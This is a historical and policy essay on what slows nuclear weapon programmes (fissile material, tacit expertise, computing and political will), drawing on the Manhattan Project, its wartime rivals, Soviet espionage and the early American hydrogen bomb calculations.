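# Expertise, materials and computing as barriers to nuclear proliferation

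## What a nuclear weapon programme needs, and how to tell what holds it back

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to new states (horizontal proliferation) and the growth or improvement of existing arsenals (vertical proliferation). The main legal barrier to horizontal proliferation is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. States that join it without nuclear weapons promise to use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance through safeguards, a system of inspections and accounting meant to detect any diversion of material.

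A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs material that will explode, people who can make that material and build a weapon from it, and some way of calculating how the weapon will behave. Governments need to know which of these slows a programme most, because inspections, export controls and secrecy rules each act on a different need. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that a first fission weapon does not require a high-performance computer. It concluded that strict limits on exporting such computers would therefore matter little compared with limits on the technology for making nuclear material.

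### From ore to weapon

In fission, a neutron splits a heavy atomic nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split further nuclei, a chain reaction follows. Weapon programmes have relied on two materials, highly enriched uranium and plutonium, to sustain an explosive chain reaction. The term fissile material covers both.

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. The two are chemically identical, so enrichment plants have to separate them by their tiny difference in mass. The Office of Nuclear Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025) describes the main industrial methods. Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through hundreds of stages of porous barriers, using enormous amounts of electricity, while centrifuges spin the gas so that the heavier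 form drifts outwards. An older method, electromagnetic separation, sorts the atoms with magnets. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 percent upwards and as weapons-grade above 90 percent. The nuclear security specialist Sébastien Philippe explains in WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026) that the early stages take the most work, because there is much more uranium-238 to remove. A stock of partly enriched uranium is therefore closer to weapons-grade than its percentage suggests.

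Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms in a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the spent fuel until someone extracts it chemically, which is called reprocessing (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Backgrounder on Plutonium*). Chemical separation is much easier than enrichment, although the intense radiation of spent fuel makes it dangerous. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) found that the uranium bomb of 1945 was simple in concept but needed extremely expensive material, and that using plutonium reduced the material cost but made the bomb far harder to design.

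Weaponisation is the work of turning fissile material into a usable weapon, from design to assembly, though some writers use the word only for assembly. The Carnegie Endowment's *Going Nuclear* (2001) judged that most states could design an early type of fission bomb on paper. Making the parts is harder. Iraq worked on the non-nuclear components for several years and had not succeeded when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work. A missile warhead takes further work because it must be small, light and able to survive the flight.

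The requirements described so far are for a fission bomb, the kind the United States used in 1945. In a hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, a fission explosion sets off fusion, the joining of light nuclei. The American test of 1952 released about 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Building a hydrogen bomb is a second project on top of building a fission bomb. The state must have a working fission bomb to use as the trigger, and must then establish that the trigger will light the fusion stage.

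### Materials, expertise and computing

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Michael Aaron Dennis in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, lists what a nation needs "in addition to the will" to build nuclear weapons. The list, which Dennis admits is incomplete, includes fissile material, processing plants, physicists, chemists, several kinds of engineers, computing power, money, a test site, and institutions able to run a very large construction project. Most of these items fall under expertise, materials or computing.

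Materials means the ore, the plants that process it, and the fissile product. Computing means the capacity to calculate, whether by people with desk calculators, by mechanical punched-card machines or by electronic computers.

Expertise is partly explicit knowledge, which people can write down as equations, drawings and instructions, and partly tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that come with practice and that written instructions do not convey. The term "tacit knowledge" goes back to the chemist Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the machine, but physicists elsewhere often failed to build one without help from somebody who had worked there. Even Merle Tuve, among the best experimentalists of the 1930s, brought in a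 Berkeley graduate to be sure of success.

A task can come to require less tacit knowledge over time. At first, only a few gifted technicians could get the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, to work, but laboratories now buy a machine that does it. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapon programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early, but does not stop it, though how much it matters is disputed.

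Expertise also includes the ability to organise. The Office of Technology Assessment listed "skillful systems integration" among the personnel needs of a nuclear weapon programme, but not of a chemical or biological one. Dennis calls the Army's choice of General Leslie Groves to run the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, "an inspired one". Groves had built the Pentagon, and had the managerial skill to assemble staff and materials across the country.

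These needs overlap, which makes them hard to rank. Making fissile material takes metallurgists, chemical engineers and plant operators, so a shortage of material may really be a shortage of skill. "Physicists need chemists to make things happen," said Cheryl Rofer, a chemist retired from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, in *Arms Control Today*'s interview *Getting to Know Cheryl Rofer* (2016). Enriched uranium, for example, was scarce during the Second World War partly because nobody had rethought the design of the centrifuge. American, British and Soviet teams all tried the machine during the war and gave up. Small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union got it working after the war, with fairly minor changes that drew on existing engineering, and it turned out to be about 50 times as efficient as the other enrichment methods. Ord attributes the wartime failures, at least those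 of the American and Soviet teams, to settling on a basic design too early and then only tinkering with it.

### Three tests of a binding barrier

A barrier is binding when easing it, rather than another barrier, would speed up the programme. Three kinds of historical evidence help identify binding barriers: the share of a programme's cost and time that each need took up, how programmes fared without it, and how they fared when outsiders supplied it.

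Cost is the easiest of these to measure, but it can understate how much a shortage of scientists holds a programme back. Most of the Manhattan Project's budget went on materials. Ord estimates that separating uranium took about 60 percent of it, and all the scientific work, theoretical and practical, took 8 percent. But a government at war can find more money far more easily than it can find more first-rate physicists. The whole American effort cost about as much as nine days of the country's war spending, while the supply of elite scientists was fixed for the length of the war, and they were also needed for radar and other projects. Ord calls them "a tightly constrained resource" despite their small share of the budget.

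A programme can also be expensive because of how a state chooses to run it. The United States did not know which method of enrichment would work, so it paid for several at once. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that Iraq spent 10 to 20 times what a minimal open programme would have cost, because it pursued several enrichment technologies, duplicated facilities and tried to keep all of it secret.

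Time is a better guide than money to what holds a programme back, but only the time that delays the result matters. If a plant needs five years to produce enough material and the designers, working at the same time, need three, halving the design time would not produce a bomb any sooner. If the plant improved and needed only two years, design would hold the programme back, even though the design work had not changed. Iran was close to this second case before the attacks of June 2025. Enrichment had been the long task, but most of the remaining time now lay in weaponisation. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within days, while a crude device would probably have taken months more and a missile warhead a year or longer.

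It is hard to tell which shortage held a programme back, because a failing programme usually lacks several things at once. The Soviet Union and Japan were both short of uranium during the Second World War, and neither had a bomb by 1945, but that shortage alone may not explain why. Wartime Germany had too little heavy water for its reactor experiments, had driven out many of its Jewish scientists, and never gave the project high priority, so fixing any one of these problems might have changed nothing. A programme that succeeds without a supposed necessity provides much stronger evidence. If a state builds a bomb without fast computers, then fast computers were not required, whatever its other circumstances.

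Outside help is the closest thing to an experiment, because one thing changes while much else stays the same. The uranium that Soviet forces found in defeated Germany brought forward the start of their first plutonium reactor by about a year, according to Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme. This is good evidence that a shortage of uranium was holding the programme back at the time. China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, but Dennis judges that the gift did little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb, because its engineers still had to learn how to build one. This evidence is weaker than the Soviet evidence because it rests on press reports and because the gift combined explicit knowledge with material, so its small effect is consistent with a shortage of skill but does not prove it.

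Outside help to a weapon programme can include people. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment was worried about unemployed Soviet weapon scientists. It expected that a few experienced individuals could speed up a programme considerably, mainly by steering it away from designs that would not work.

### Ord's diagram: steps that are all required, and steps with alternatives

These tests treat each need separately, but a programme has to meet them in combination. Ord's study diagrams the prerequisites of the 1945 bombs as nested boxes. A programme needs every box in a vertical stack but only one of the boxes set side by side. At the top level, a bomb required the basic scientific ideas, major political commitment, and the development of either a uranium or a plutonium bomb. Ord grades each step from "easy", which almost every major power could manage in under a year, to "extreme", which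 took many years of worldwide science or the largest industrial project yet attempted.

The reactor branch shows the logic at work. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons down, and the wartime programmes had two candidates, graphite and heavy water. For either one, a programme had to understand the substance, obtain it, and obtain uranium. Written out:

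(graphite understood AND graphite obtained AND uranium obtained) OR (heavy water understood AND heavy water obtained AND uranium obtained)

Uranium appears on both sides, so the expression simplifies:

uranium obtained AND (graphite understood and obtained OR heavy water understood and obtained)

A state could use either heavy water or suitable graphite as a reactor moderator, so a shortage of one alone would not stop it. A state without uranium had no alternative. The more alternatives a step has, the weaker it is as a barrier, so an outside power that wants to block a programme does best to look for a step that every route shares.

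German scientists measured graphite wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and ruled it out as a moderator. They then depended on heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The shortage of heavy water would have been a weaker barrier if they had known that graphite could work. How far a scarce material holds a programme back therefore depends on whether the programme knows of an alternative, as well as on whether one exists.

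The diagram has limits, some of which Ord points out. It does not give the order of the steps, so it cannot by itself show which one determines the date of the first bomb. It also leaves out looser connections, such as how reactor research helped scientists understand uranium. The grades are one author's judgement of how five powers fared in the 1940s, so a step graded extreme then may not be extreme now.

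### Political will, and what the state is trying to build

The diagram shows major political commitment as a requirement with no alternative, which makes it a fourth condition alongside materials, expertise and computing. The United States spent more than 100 times as much in the last three years of its wartime programme as in the three years before, and the main difference between the two periods was a decision by its leaders. Political will also affects how to interpret the historical record, because some states keep the technical option open without using it. Just Security explains that this policy, called hedging, lets them move quickly if they ever take the political decision. In April 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, named Poland, South Korea and Japan as countries debating whether to seek nuclear weapons, The Jerusalem Post reported. Japan's lack of a bomb is therefore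 not evidence of how hard bombs are to build.

Rofer gives reasons for not building nuclear weapons in *Why Nations Don't Want Nuclear Weapons*, a 2026 post on the blogs Lawyers, Guns & Money and Nuclear Diner, the second of which she co-founded. The reasons include the cost, the break with the treaty, and the danger that an enemy attacks the plants before any weapon is ready. She discusses the technical side briefly, saying that knowledge and computing power are "relatively easy to come by" and that the rest of a programme is difficult and expensive. The Office of Technology Assessment and the Carnegie Endowment likewise rank fissile material first among the technical obstacles. But Rofer's list of difficult things includes running thousands of centrifuges, handling plutonium and shaping explosives precisely, all of which take practised people. Her claim about knowledge is therefore most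 convincing for explicit knowledge, and it does not refute Dennis's argument about tacit knowledge.

Rofer's ranking may also hold for one kind of weapon and fail for another. The case against computing as a barrier is strong for a first fission bomb but weaker for the hydrogen bomb. Fitzpatrick's *Making Light of the Light Elements*, a chapter of a history of the American project, treats computing as a significant obstacle, though "only one of several critical problems". Another was the supply of nuclear materials, which the Los Alamos scientists recognised later. Once a design works, the size of an arsenal depends heavily on how fast the plants produce material. After the single uranium bomb of August 1945, the United States would not have had enough enriched uranium for a second until January 1946. Dennis thinks Iraq, which before 1991 relied on the electromagnetic method the United States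 had used, might in time have built one bomb but could never have become a major producer with it.

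## The Manhattan Project and its wartime rivals

The United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all worked towards an atomic bomb during the Second World War, but only the United States built one. Ord treats the five programmes as something of a natural experiment. All of them started from the discovery of nuclear fission, which became public in January 1939, but they differed in money, materials, political backing and mistakes.

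The American programme began small. In March 1939 naval officers gave Columbia University $1,500 for Enrico Fermi's measurements on graphite, according to *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), a survey of wartime reactor experiments. Committees with little money then oversaw the work for three years. In November 1941 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that uranium bombs could be ready in three or four years, at a cost of $80 million to $130 million. The estimate of the date was about right, as the Hiroshima bomb followed some three years and nine months later. The cost estimate was too low by roughly a factor of ten, because the enrichment plants alone cost a billion dollars. The first uranium bomb and the first plutonium bomb were ready within three days of each other. Ord attributes this to a strict timetable and a government willing to pay to meet it.

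### Where the money and the people went

The official historians Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson published the project's accounts up to the end of 1945. The figures below are from those accounts, as cited in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, and are in dollars of the time.

| Item | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant, Oak Ridge | 512 | 27% |
| Electromagnetic plant, Oak Ridge | 478 | 25% |
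| Thermal diffusion plant, Oak Ridge | 16 | 1% |
| Headquarters and utilities, Oak Ridge | 156 | 8% |
| Pilot plutonium plant, Oak Ridge | 27 | 1% |
| Hanford plutonium works | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Ord's figures of 27 percent for gaseous diffusion and 25 percent for electromagnetic separation match these accounts. Ord's 60 percent for uranium separation as a whole is a little too broad, because it is the total for Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site, which also housed the pilot plutonium plant and a large headquarters. The three enrichment plants together took 53 percent. Most of the site's utilities presumably served them, so a fair range for enrichment is 53 to 61 percent.

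Ord's estimate of $1.83 billion for the programme's cost up to August 1945 includes $76 million for converting bombers and training their crews. That sum appears to be in 1996 dollars. If so, it would be about $7 million in wartime money, and the total would be nearer $1.76 billion.

In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein estimates that about 80 percent of the project's spending went to the plants that made fissile material. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for 4 percent. Nearly three-quarters of all spending went to buildings and equipment, and a quarter to running them. Wellerstein argues that the project was more a feat of industrial production than of research. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, made a similar point to Congress in 1945: "if there had been only scientists, there also would be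 no atomic bomb".

The workforce was just as lopsided. Contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944, according to the project personnel records used in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). That figure excludes several thousand soldiers and doesn't reflect the very high turnover. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, an average of a fifth of the construction workers left every month. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people in total had worked on the bomb by August 1945, which is why some accounts give a figure near 125,000 and others one near half a million. About two-thirds of the labour went into construction. Nobody counted the scientists, but the Atomic Heritage Foundation gave Ord an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000, with a third to a half of them at Los Alamos.

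### Expensive uranium, difficult plutonium

Enrichment made the uranium route costly, but the bomb itself was fairly simple. It was a gun-type weapon, which fires one piece of uranium at another, and Ord rates its design as easy compared with the rest of the programme.

The difficulty with plutonium was the bomb itself. Extracting the plutonium from reactor fuel required new chemistry, and the radiation was so dangerous that operators ran the plant by remote control, watching through an early form of closed-circuit television. Even so, Hanford and the pilot plant together cost $417 million, compared with nearly $1.2 billion for enrichment and its utilities, and the plutonium route produced more bombs.

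Los Alamos at first planned to use the gun method for both uranium and plutonium. By the summer of 1944, Emilio Segrè's group had shown that a gun-type bomb using plutonium from a reactor would fizzle, because the chain reaction would begin before the pieces had come together. According to *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021), a history of computing at wartime Los Alamos, the laboratory could not drop plutonium because the project expected to have enough enriched uranium for only one bomb by the summer of 1945, but enough plutonium for several.

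The alternative was implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze the plutonium inwards. Seth Neddermeyer had been testing the idea on a small scale. In late 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann persuaded the laboratory's leaders to take it more seriously, partly because it might need less fissile material. In spring 1944 Hans Bethe, who led the Theoretical Division, set up an implosion group under Edward Teller. Teller was more interested in the hydrogen bomb, so Bethe gave the job to Rudolf Peierls, a member of the British team. In August Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion. The laboratory's founders had expected to need about 300 staff, but by the end of the war some 7,000 people were living and working there.

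The date of the uranium bomb therefore depended on when enough material was available. For the plutonium bomb, design was at least as pressing a barrier as material from the summer of 1944, although Los Alamos took only 4 percent of the budget. Ord doubts that implosion would have worked in time without the expertise of von Neumann, Teller and George Kistiakowsky. Ord also suggests that the Americans may have been lucky not to foresee the design problem earlier, because if they had, they might have abandoned plutonium altogether.

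### Calculating by hand and by punched card

In 1942 the word "computer" usually meant a person who did calculations. That spring the Berkeley physicists Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson assembled a group with mechanical desk calculators to work out how much fissile material a bomb would need. They found that a gun-type weapon was feasible but would need up to six times as much material as some earlier estimates had suggested. Their work contributed to the report that led the US government to commit to building the bomb.

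Frankel and Nelson set up a similar group at Los Alamos in 1943. It began with about a dozen volunteers, many of them scientists' wives with degrees in mathematics or science, and grew to 25 people, about half of them from the Women's Army Corps. A supervisor broke each problem into simple steps, and five or six human computers worked on them at once. Each checked her work twice before the supervisor checked it again, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Human Computers of Los Alamos* (2017). Most problems took from part of a day to a few days.

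By late 1943 the hand-computing group was falling behind on calculations for the awkward shapes inside the gun-type bomb, so the laboratory ordered IBM punched-card accounting machines. They arrived on 4 April 1944 (Archer, 2021, *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*). By then implosion had become the more urgent problem, so the laboratory used the machines for that instead. Operators punched the starting state of a simulated implosion onto a deck of cards and passed the deck through about a dozen machine steps, which moved the simulation forward by one small interval of time. They then repeated the process for the next interval. Human computers did the steps that were too complex for the machines. In a contest that April, the hand-computing group kept pace with the machines for two days before tiring.

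Lewis says the first implosion simulation took three months, but Archer says it was finished in May, less than two months after the machines arrived. Later simulations took about three weeks. Some of the improvement came from special multipliers that IBM built for Los Alamos, which reduced the handling of cards, but a large part came from the operators. The physicist Richard Feynman got permission to tell them what the calculations were for, and they worked out how to run two or three problems at once on cards of different colours. Archer reports that the group had been completing fewer than one simulation a month, then completed 12 between April and July 1945.

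The simulations helped to rule out the implosion design the laboratory had favoured until late 1944, and they supported the more practical one its leaders chose to build. The Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, confirmed the simulations' predictions. Seidel (1996), in *From Mars to Minerva*, calls the IBM machines "crucial" to the plutonium bomb.

Calculation almost certainly did not delay the uranium bomb. The hand group had workable methods for it by the summer of 1944, a year before there was enough uranium. The answer is less certain for the plutonium bomb. The IBM group completed no simulations in March 1945, only four months before Trinity, and its machines were so busy that the laboratory sent some calculations to Columbia University. But neither Lewis nor Archer, who both work at Los Alamos and have good reason to stress the importance of computing, says the test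 had to wait for a result, though a slower group might well have delayed it.

The equipment was also easy to get by the standards of the project. Los Alamos relied on eight core machines, at a time when IBM was already leasing 2,000 multipliers of the same basic type to customers. People who could use such machines for science were much rarer. Naomi Livesay, a mathematician, was the only person at the laboratory with formal training on them, and Lewis credits her timely arrival with getting the implosion work started within about a week of the machines' delivery. ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, came too late to be used for either bomb.

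Los Alamos relied heavily on calculation partly because it had little to experiment with. *Computers*, a page in the Department of Energy's online history of the project, states that shortages of material and scientists ruled out extensive experiments, so theory was the only way to test central parts of the designs before Trinity. This slightly overstates the case, since Neddermeyer was imploding ordinary metal cylinders, and von Neumann proposed scale experiments when desk calculators could not predict how the compressed material would finally behave. But a full test used up a bomb's worth of fissile material. The laboratory could spare enough plutonium for one but not enough uranium, and the uranium bomb was used on Hiroshima without a full test.

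The wartime project had little material to spare, so computing mattered more to it than it would to a state with plenty, which could settle some of the same questions by experiment. Calculations could keep the project from wasting material on a bad design, but the project still had to produce that material.

### Four programmes without a bomb

The other four powers fell short for different reasons. The table follows Ord's account, except on German graphite, where it follows later research.

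| Country | Political commitment | Uranium | Main scientific errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Minor until September 1942, then far larger than any rival's | Sufficient | Overlooked the workable type of uranium bomb for two years |
| Britain | Moderate from 1940 | Sufficient | Misjudged graphite |
| Germany | Moderate from 1939, reduced in 1942 | Sufficient | Mostly used an inefficient reactor layout |
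| Soviet Union | Low from 1941, moderate from 1943 | Very short | Believed that reactors needed enriched uranium |
| Japan | Moderate from 1941 | Very short | None that Ord describes |

Britain is the best evidence that good theory was not enough to build a bomb. Its MAUD Committee concluded in July 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible and described fairly accurately how one would work. American scientists had missed the basic point that a bomb's chain reaction must use fast neutrons, because with slow ones the uranium would blow itself apart too soon. The British sent their report to Washington, where Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, filed it away without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and helped to win support for a much larger American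 effort. Despite its lead in theory, Britain did not build the plants needed to produce material for a bomb, and its scientists later joined the American project.

The same episode shows that a scientific error alone did not have to end a bomb program. The Americans made a serious error and recovered because an ally corrected it and they then had the money to act on the correction.

Germany started early, and by the autumn of 1939 the army had taken over a rival uranium project and its stock of uranium oxide. The army's support did not last. In December 1941, with German forces stalled outside Moscow, it told its physicists that it could justify the work only if they were certain of a practical use soon. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading theorist, advised the munitions minister, Albert Speer, that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no method of enriching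 uranium on a large scale. Reed writes that Speer then approved only some construction projects, including a bunker for a reactor. American leaders had no proven method either, but they paid for several at once. Germany's lack of material was thus one reason for its lack of commitment, which makes the two hard to separate.

Impurities in German graphite mattered more than the faulty measurement by Walther Bothe in January 1941 that is usually blamed for pushing Germany towards heavy water. Ord and Reed both give the usual explanation. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the German reports and simulated Bothe's experiment with modern data. They found that his result was about a fifth too high, but that the Americans had relied on the same faulty value for carbon and made a similar error. Bothe's sample, from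 the purest carbon that German industry made in quantity, contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons, than any graphite Fermi considered. In a review of February 1942, the German army recognised that the sample was impure and judged it practically impossible to make anything purer.

The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. They succeeded after a Pennsylvania company found an unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, and the government gave the reactor project priority with the largest manufacturer. Germany was short of coke even for making steel.

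Park and colleagues make a strong case about the graphite's purity, because their simulation agrees closely with a separate German measurement of the boron. Their case is weaker on whether Germany could have obtained purer graphite by trying harder. A manager at Siemens, which made the graphite, told Heisenberg in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small amount of purer material in 1940, though a reactor needed many tonnes. Ord's diagram puts the German failure under understanding graphite, but on this evidence it belongs mainly under acquiring it, because knowing more about graphite would not have given Germany a usable supply.

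Japan is less informative. It had about 100 researchers and too little uranium, so its failure cannot show which shortage mattered more.

None of the four rivals built a full-scale plant for making fissile material during the war, and none committed as much to the effort as the United States did. Either fact could explain why only the United States built a bomb during the war, and five cases are too few to tell which does. They are evidence against the idea that a lack of scientific insight decided the outcome, since Britain had the insight first.

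### Soviet espionage and German uranium

The Soviet programme is a better test, because it received knowledge from spies well before it received uranium. Soviet physicists guessed in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb, after the names of well-known scientists disappeared from the journals. But the German invasion of 1941 made their own project a low priority, and in 1943 it had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

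That year spies reported that Britain and the United States were working on reactors that used natural uranium. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which uranium and moderator formed a uniform mixture, and had calculated correctly that these would need enriched uranium. According to Ord, after the reports they almost immediately found the better arrangement, lumps of uranium spaced through the moderator. The hint was enough because they already had the skill to work out the rest. Spies also told them about plutonium and its use in a bomb.

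In 1943 the Soviet Union held only a couple of tonnes of uranium, far too little for a graphite reactor. A heavy water reactor would have needed much less uranium, but the country had hardly any heavy water either. The first Soviet reactor, the experimental F-1, did not run until the end of 1946, although Reed notes that its design drew on stolen plans of an American one. This delay supports Igor Kurchatov's estimate that captured German uranium brought the first plutonium reactor forward by about a year.

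The estimate is still one man's judgement, which Ord takes from the historian Richard Rhodes, and it does not fully isolate the effect of the uranium supply. The Soviet leadership expanded the programme sharply after Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible, so money and labour were growing at the same time as the uranium supply. No one can say how many years the espionage saved either, because the physicists might have found their own mistake once they had enough uranium to make reactors worth reconsidering.

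Even with the stolen information, the Soviet Union faced an industrial job as large as the American one. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, whereas the United States had needed just under three years after its own major commitment. Wellerstein cites estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet bomb. Recovery from a devastating war explains part of the difference. But if the main obstacle had been a lack of designs and scientific results, a programme that had stolen so many of them should have been much smaller.

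### Did haste inflate the cost of material?

The American accounts are weaker evidence than they seem that material was the main barrier, because the project was in a great hurry. Its managers built several kinds of enrichment plant at once. They also built heavy water plants in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors, but never used the heavy water on a large scale. A country with more time might have chosen one method and spent far less.

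The accounts suggest that material would have taken most of the money even if the United States had pursued only one route to the bomb. Without the enrichment plants, the Oak Ridge headquarters and utilities, and the heavy water plants, a project based on plutonium alone would have cost roughly $700 million. Hanford, the pilot plant and the special materials, which were mostly uranium, make up 74 percent of that sum, and Los Alamos 11 percent. Some of the special materials served the uranium route, but excluding them all lowers the material share only to 70 percent. A project that relied on uranium and built just one of the two large enrichment plants would have spent about 80 percent on material.

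So haste and duplication raised the total cost but did not create the imbalance between material and design. Some of the duplication also proved useful. Late in the war, the engineers realised that each enrichment method worked best over a different range of enrichment, and they greatly improved output by feeding the product of one plant into the next.

The objection is stronger when applied to time. Paying for everything at once shortened the wait for material, but the same deadline made first-rate scientists scarcer. A slower programme could have trained more people or let a small team work for longer, though it would still have needed a plant. Centrifuges later made enrichment far more efficient, so the plant did not always have to be as big as Oak Ridge, and the $1.9 billion is a poor guide to what a later state would have to spend.

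## The American hydrogen bomb, 1942 to 1952

Computing probably did not determine when either wartime bomb was ready, but there is a stronger case that it delayed the hydrogen bomb. That weapon took the United States ten years, from the first serious discussions in 1942 to a test in November 1952. The historian Anne Fitzpatrick, in *Teller's Technical Nemeses*, argues that the hydrogen bomb took so much longer than the fission bomb mainly because its designers lacked computing power. Her dissertation, *Igniting the Light Elements* (1998), however, calls it "incorrect" to say that computing slowed the programme as a whole, though it describes computing as an overwhelming problem for one design, which occupied Los Alamos until 1951.

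### The Super

In 1941, Enrico Fermi asked Edward Teller whether a fission bomb could set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium comes from water and is cheap, and in principle the explosion could be as large as the designers liked. Teller at first calculated that the idea would fail. The next year he and Emil Konopinski set out to confirm this but became convinced that it would work. They presented the idea to a meeting of physicists in Berkeley that summer, where Hans Bethe found that Teller had overlooked a way the fuel would lose heat. Konopinski then suggested adding tritium, a much rarer form of hydrogen, to make the fuel easier to ignite. The physicists called the proposed weapon the Super.

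The answer kept changing because the problem was unusually hard to calculate. The central question for a fission bomb is whether neutrons multiply fast enough, but for the Super it was whether fusion would heat the fuel faster than the fuel lost heat to its surroundings. To find out, the physicists had to calculate the motion of the fuel, the reactions in it and the flow of energy through it together, because each affected the others. They also had to establish both whether the fuel would ignite and whether the burning would then spread through the rest of it.

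Teller's group worked on the hydrogen bomb during the war, but in early 1944 it found that heat loss was worse than it had thought. The laboratory's board let some theoretical work continue as long as it did not interfere with the fission bomb.

### Six weeks on ENIAC

John von Neumann heard about ENIAC by chance in the summer of 1944, when he met one of its directors, Herman Goldstine, on a railway platform. The Army was paying for the machine to calculate artillery tables, but von Neumann arranged for Los Alamos to use it first. Nicholas Metropolis, Stanley Frankel and Anthony Turkevich ran the ignition half of the Super problem on it for about six weeks in December 1945 and January 1946.

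The physicists had severely simplified the calculation, but it still needed a million punched cards and 95 percent of the machine's control capacity. It followed changes in only one dimension and left out several ways the fuel could gain or lose heat. The result therefore could not settle the question, which was about the balance of heat. The three physicists wrote that much of the time should be "written off to education".

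Teller was more hopeful. In April 1946 he held a conference of 31 people at Los Alamos to review the work, and its report concluded that a Super could probably be built and would work. Fitzpatrick found that this optimism rested on a minority of the ENIAC runs. Robert Serber, who attended, thought the draft report "really incredible" and agreed with Teller on milder wording, but the final version did not include it. Two years later Teller and Foster Evans rechecked one of the most encouraging runs by hand and decided it was wrong. Teller's estimate of how much tritium a Super would need more than doubled.

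Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team and a Soviet spy, also attended the conference. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that he could have passed on only mistaken assumptions and incomplete calculations.

### Waiting for faster machines

Von Neumann began planning a much faster computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1945. Los Alamos decided to build a copy, later named MANIAC. In July 1948 von Neumann told Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director, that with a little luck the laboratory could have a fast machine by the end of 1949 or the first half of 1950. MANIAC was not ready until the spring of 1952, and the Princeton machine was late too. The delay at Los Alamos was partly due to a housing shortage. Bradbury had nowhere to put new staff, and Metropolis did not return from Chicago to build the computer until January 1949.

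Meanwhile, the theorists prepared a full calculation for computers that did not yet exist. Bethe's *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954 and published in 1982, reports that they laid the plans in September 1948 and had almost finished the mathematics by December 1949. By the time adequate computers arrived, the best of them were being used for a different design.

The alternative was to have people do the calculation, which von Neumann estimated would take 100 human computers four years, according to Fitzpatrick. He expected the Princeton machine to take 24 to 30 hours. Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos and a close friend of von Neumann, suggested in January 1949 that 50 or 100 people might do it in six months, though he may have had a simpler version of the calculation in mind.

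By von Neumann's figure, the job would have taken the wartime hand-computing group of 25 people 16 years, or 400 person-years. That is not much for a national weapons programme, and the wartime project had employed more than 100,000 people at once. Nobody proposed such an effort, even after the government made the hydrogen bomb a priority in 1950. By then it would also have been of limited use, because a four-year calculation started in 1949 would have finished after MANIAC came into service.

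The computing shortage was also partly a matter of priorities. Los Alamos used ENIAC extensively in the late 1940s, but for fission weapons. After the run of 1945–46, it did not run another hydrogen bomb calculation on the machine until 1950. ENIAC was too small for the full Super problem, but the 1950 run still produced useful evidence. The laboratory could probably have had some of that evidence a year or two earlier if it had given the work higher priority.

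### An answer by hand

In January 1950, five months after the first Soviet fission test, President Truman announced that the United States would continue work on the hydrogen bomb, and Los Alamos went from a five-day to a six-day week. Ulam and Cornelius Everett, a mathematician from the University of Wisconsin, decided not to wait for the Princeton computer. They simplified the plan the theorists had drawn up for that machine and worked through the ignition problem with slide rules and human computers.

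They used the Monte Carlo method, which Ulam and von Neumann had developed a few years earlier. Ulam thought of it while playing solitaire during an illness. The chance of winning is hard to calculate, but anyone can estimate it by dealing many games and counting the wins. Similarly, a physicist who can't solve the equations for an enormous number of particles can use random numbers to decide what happens to a sample of them, and treat the sample as representative.

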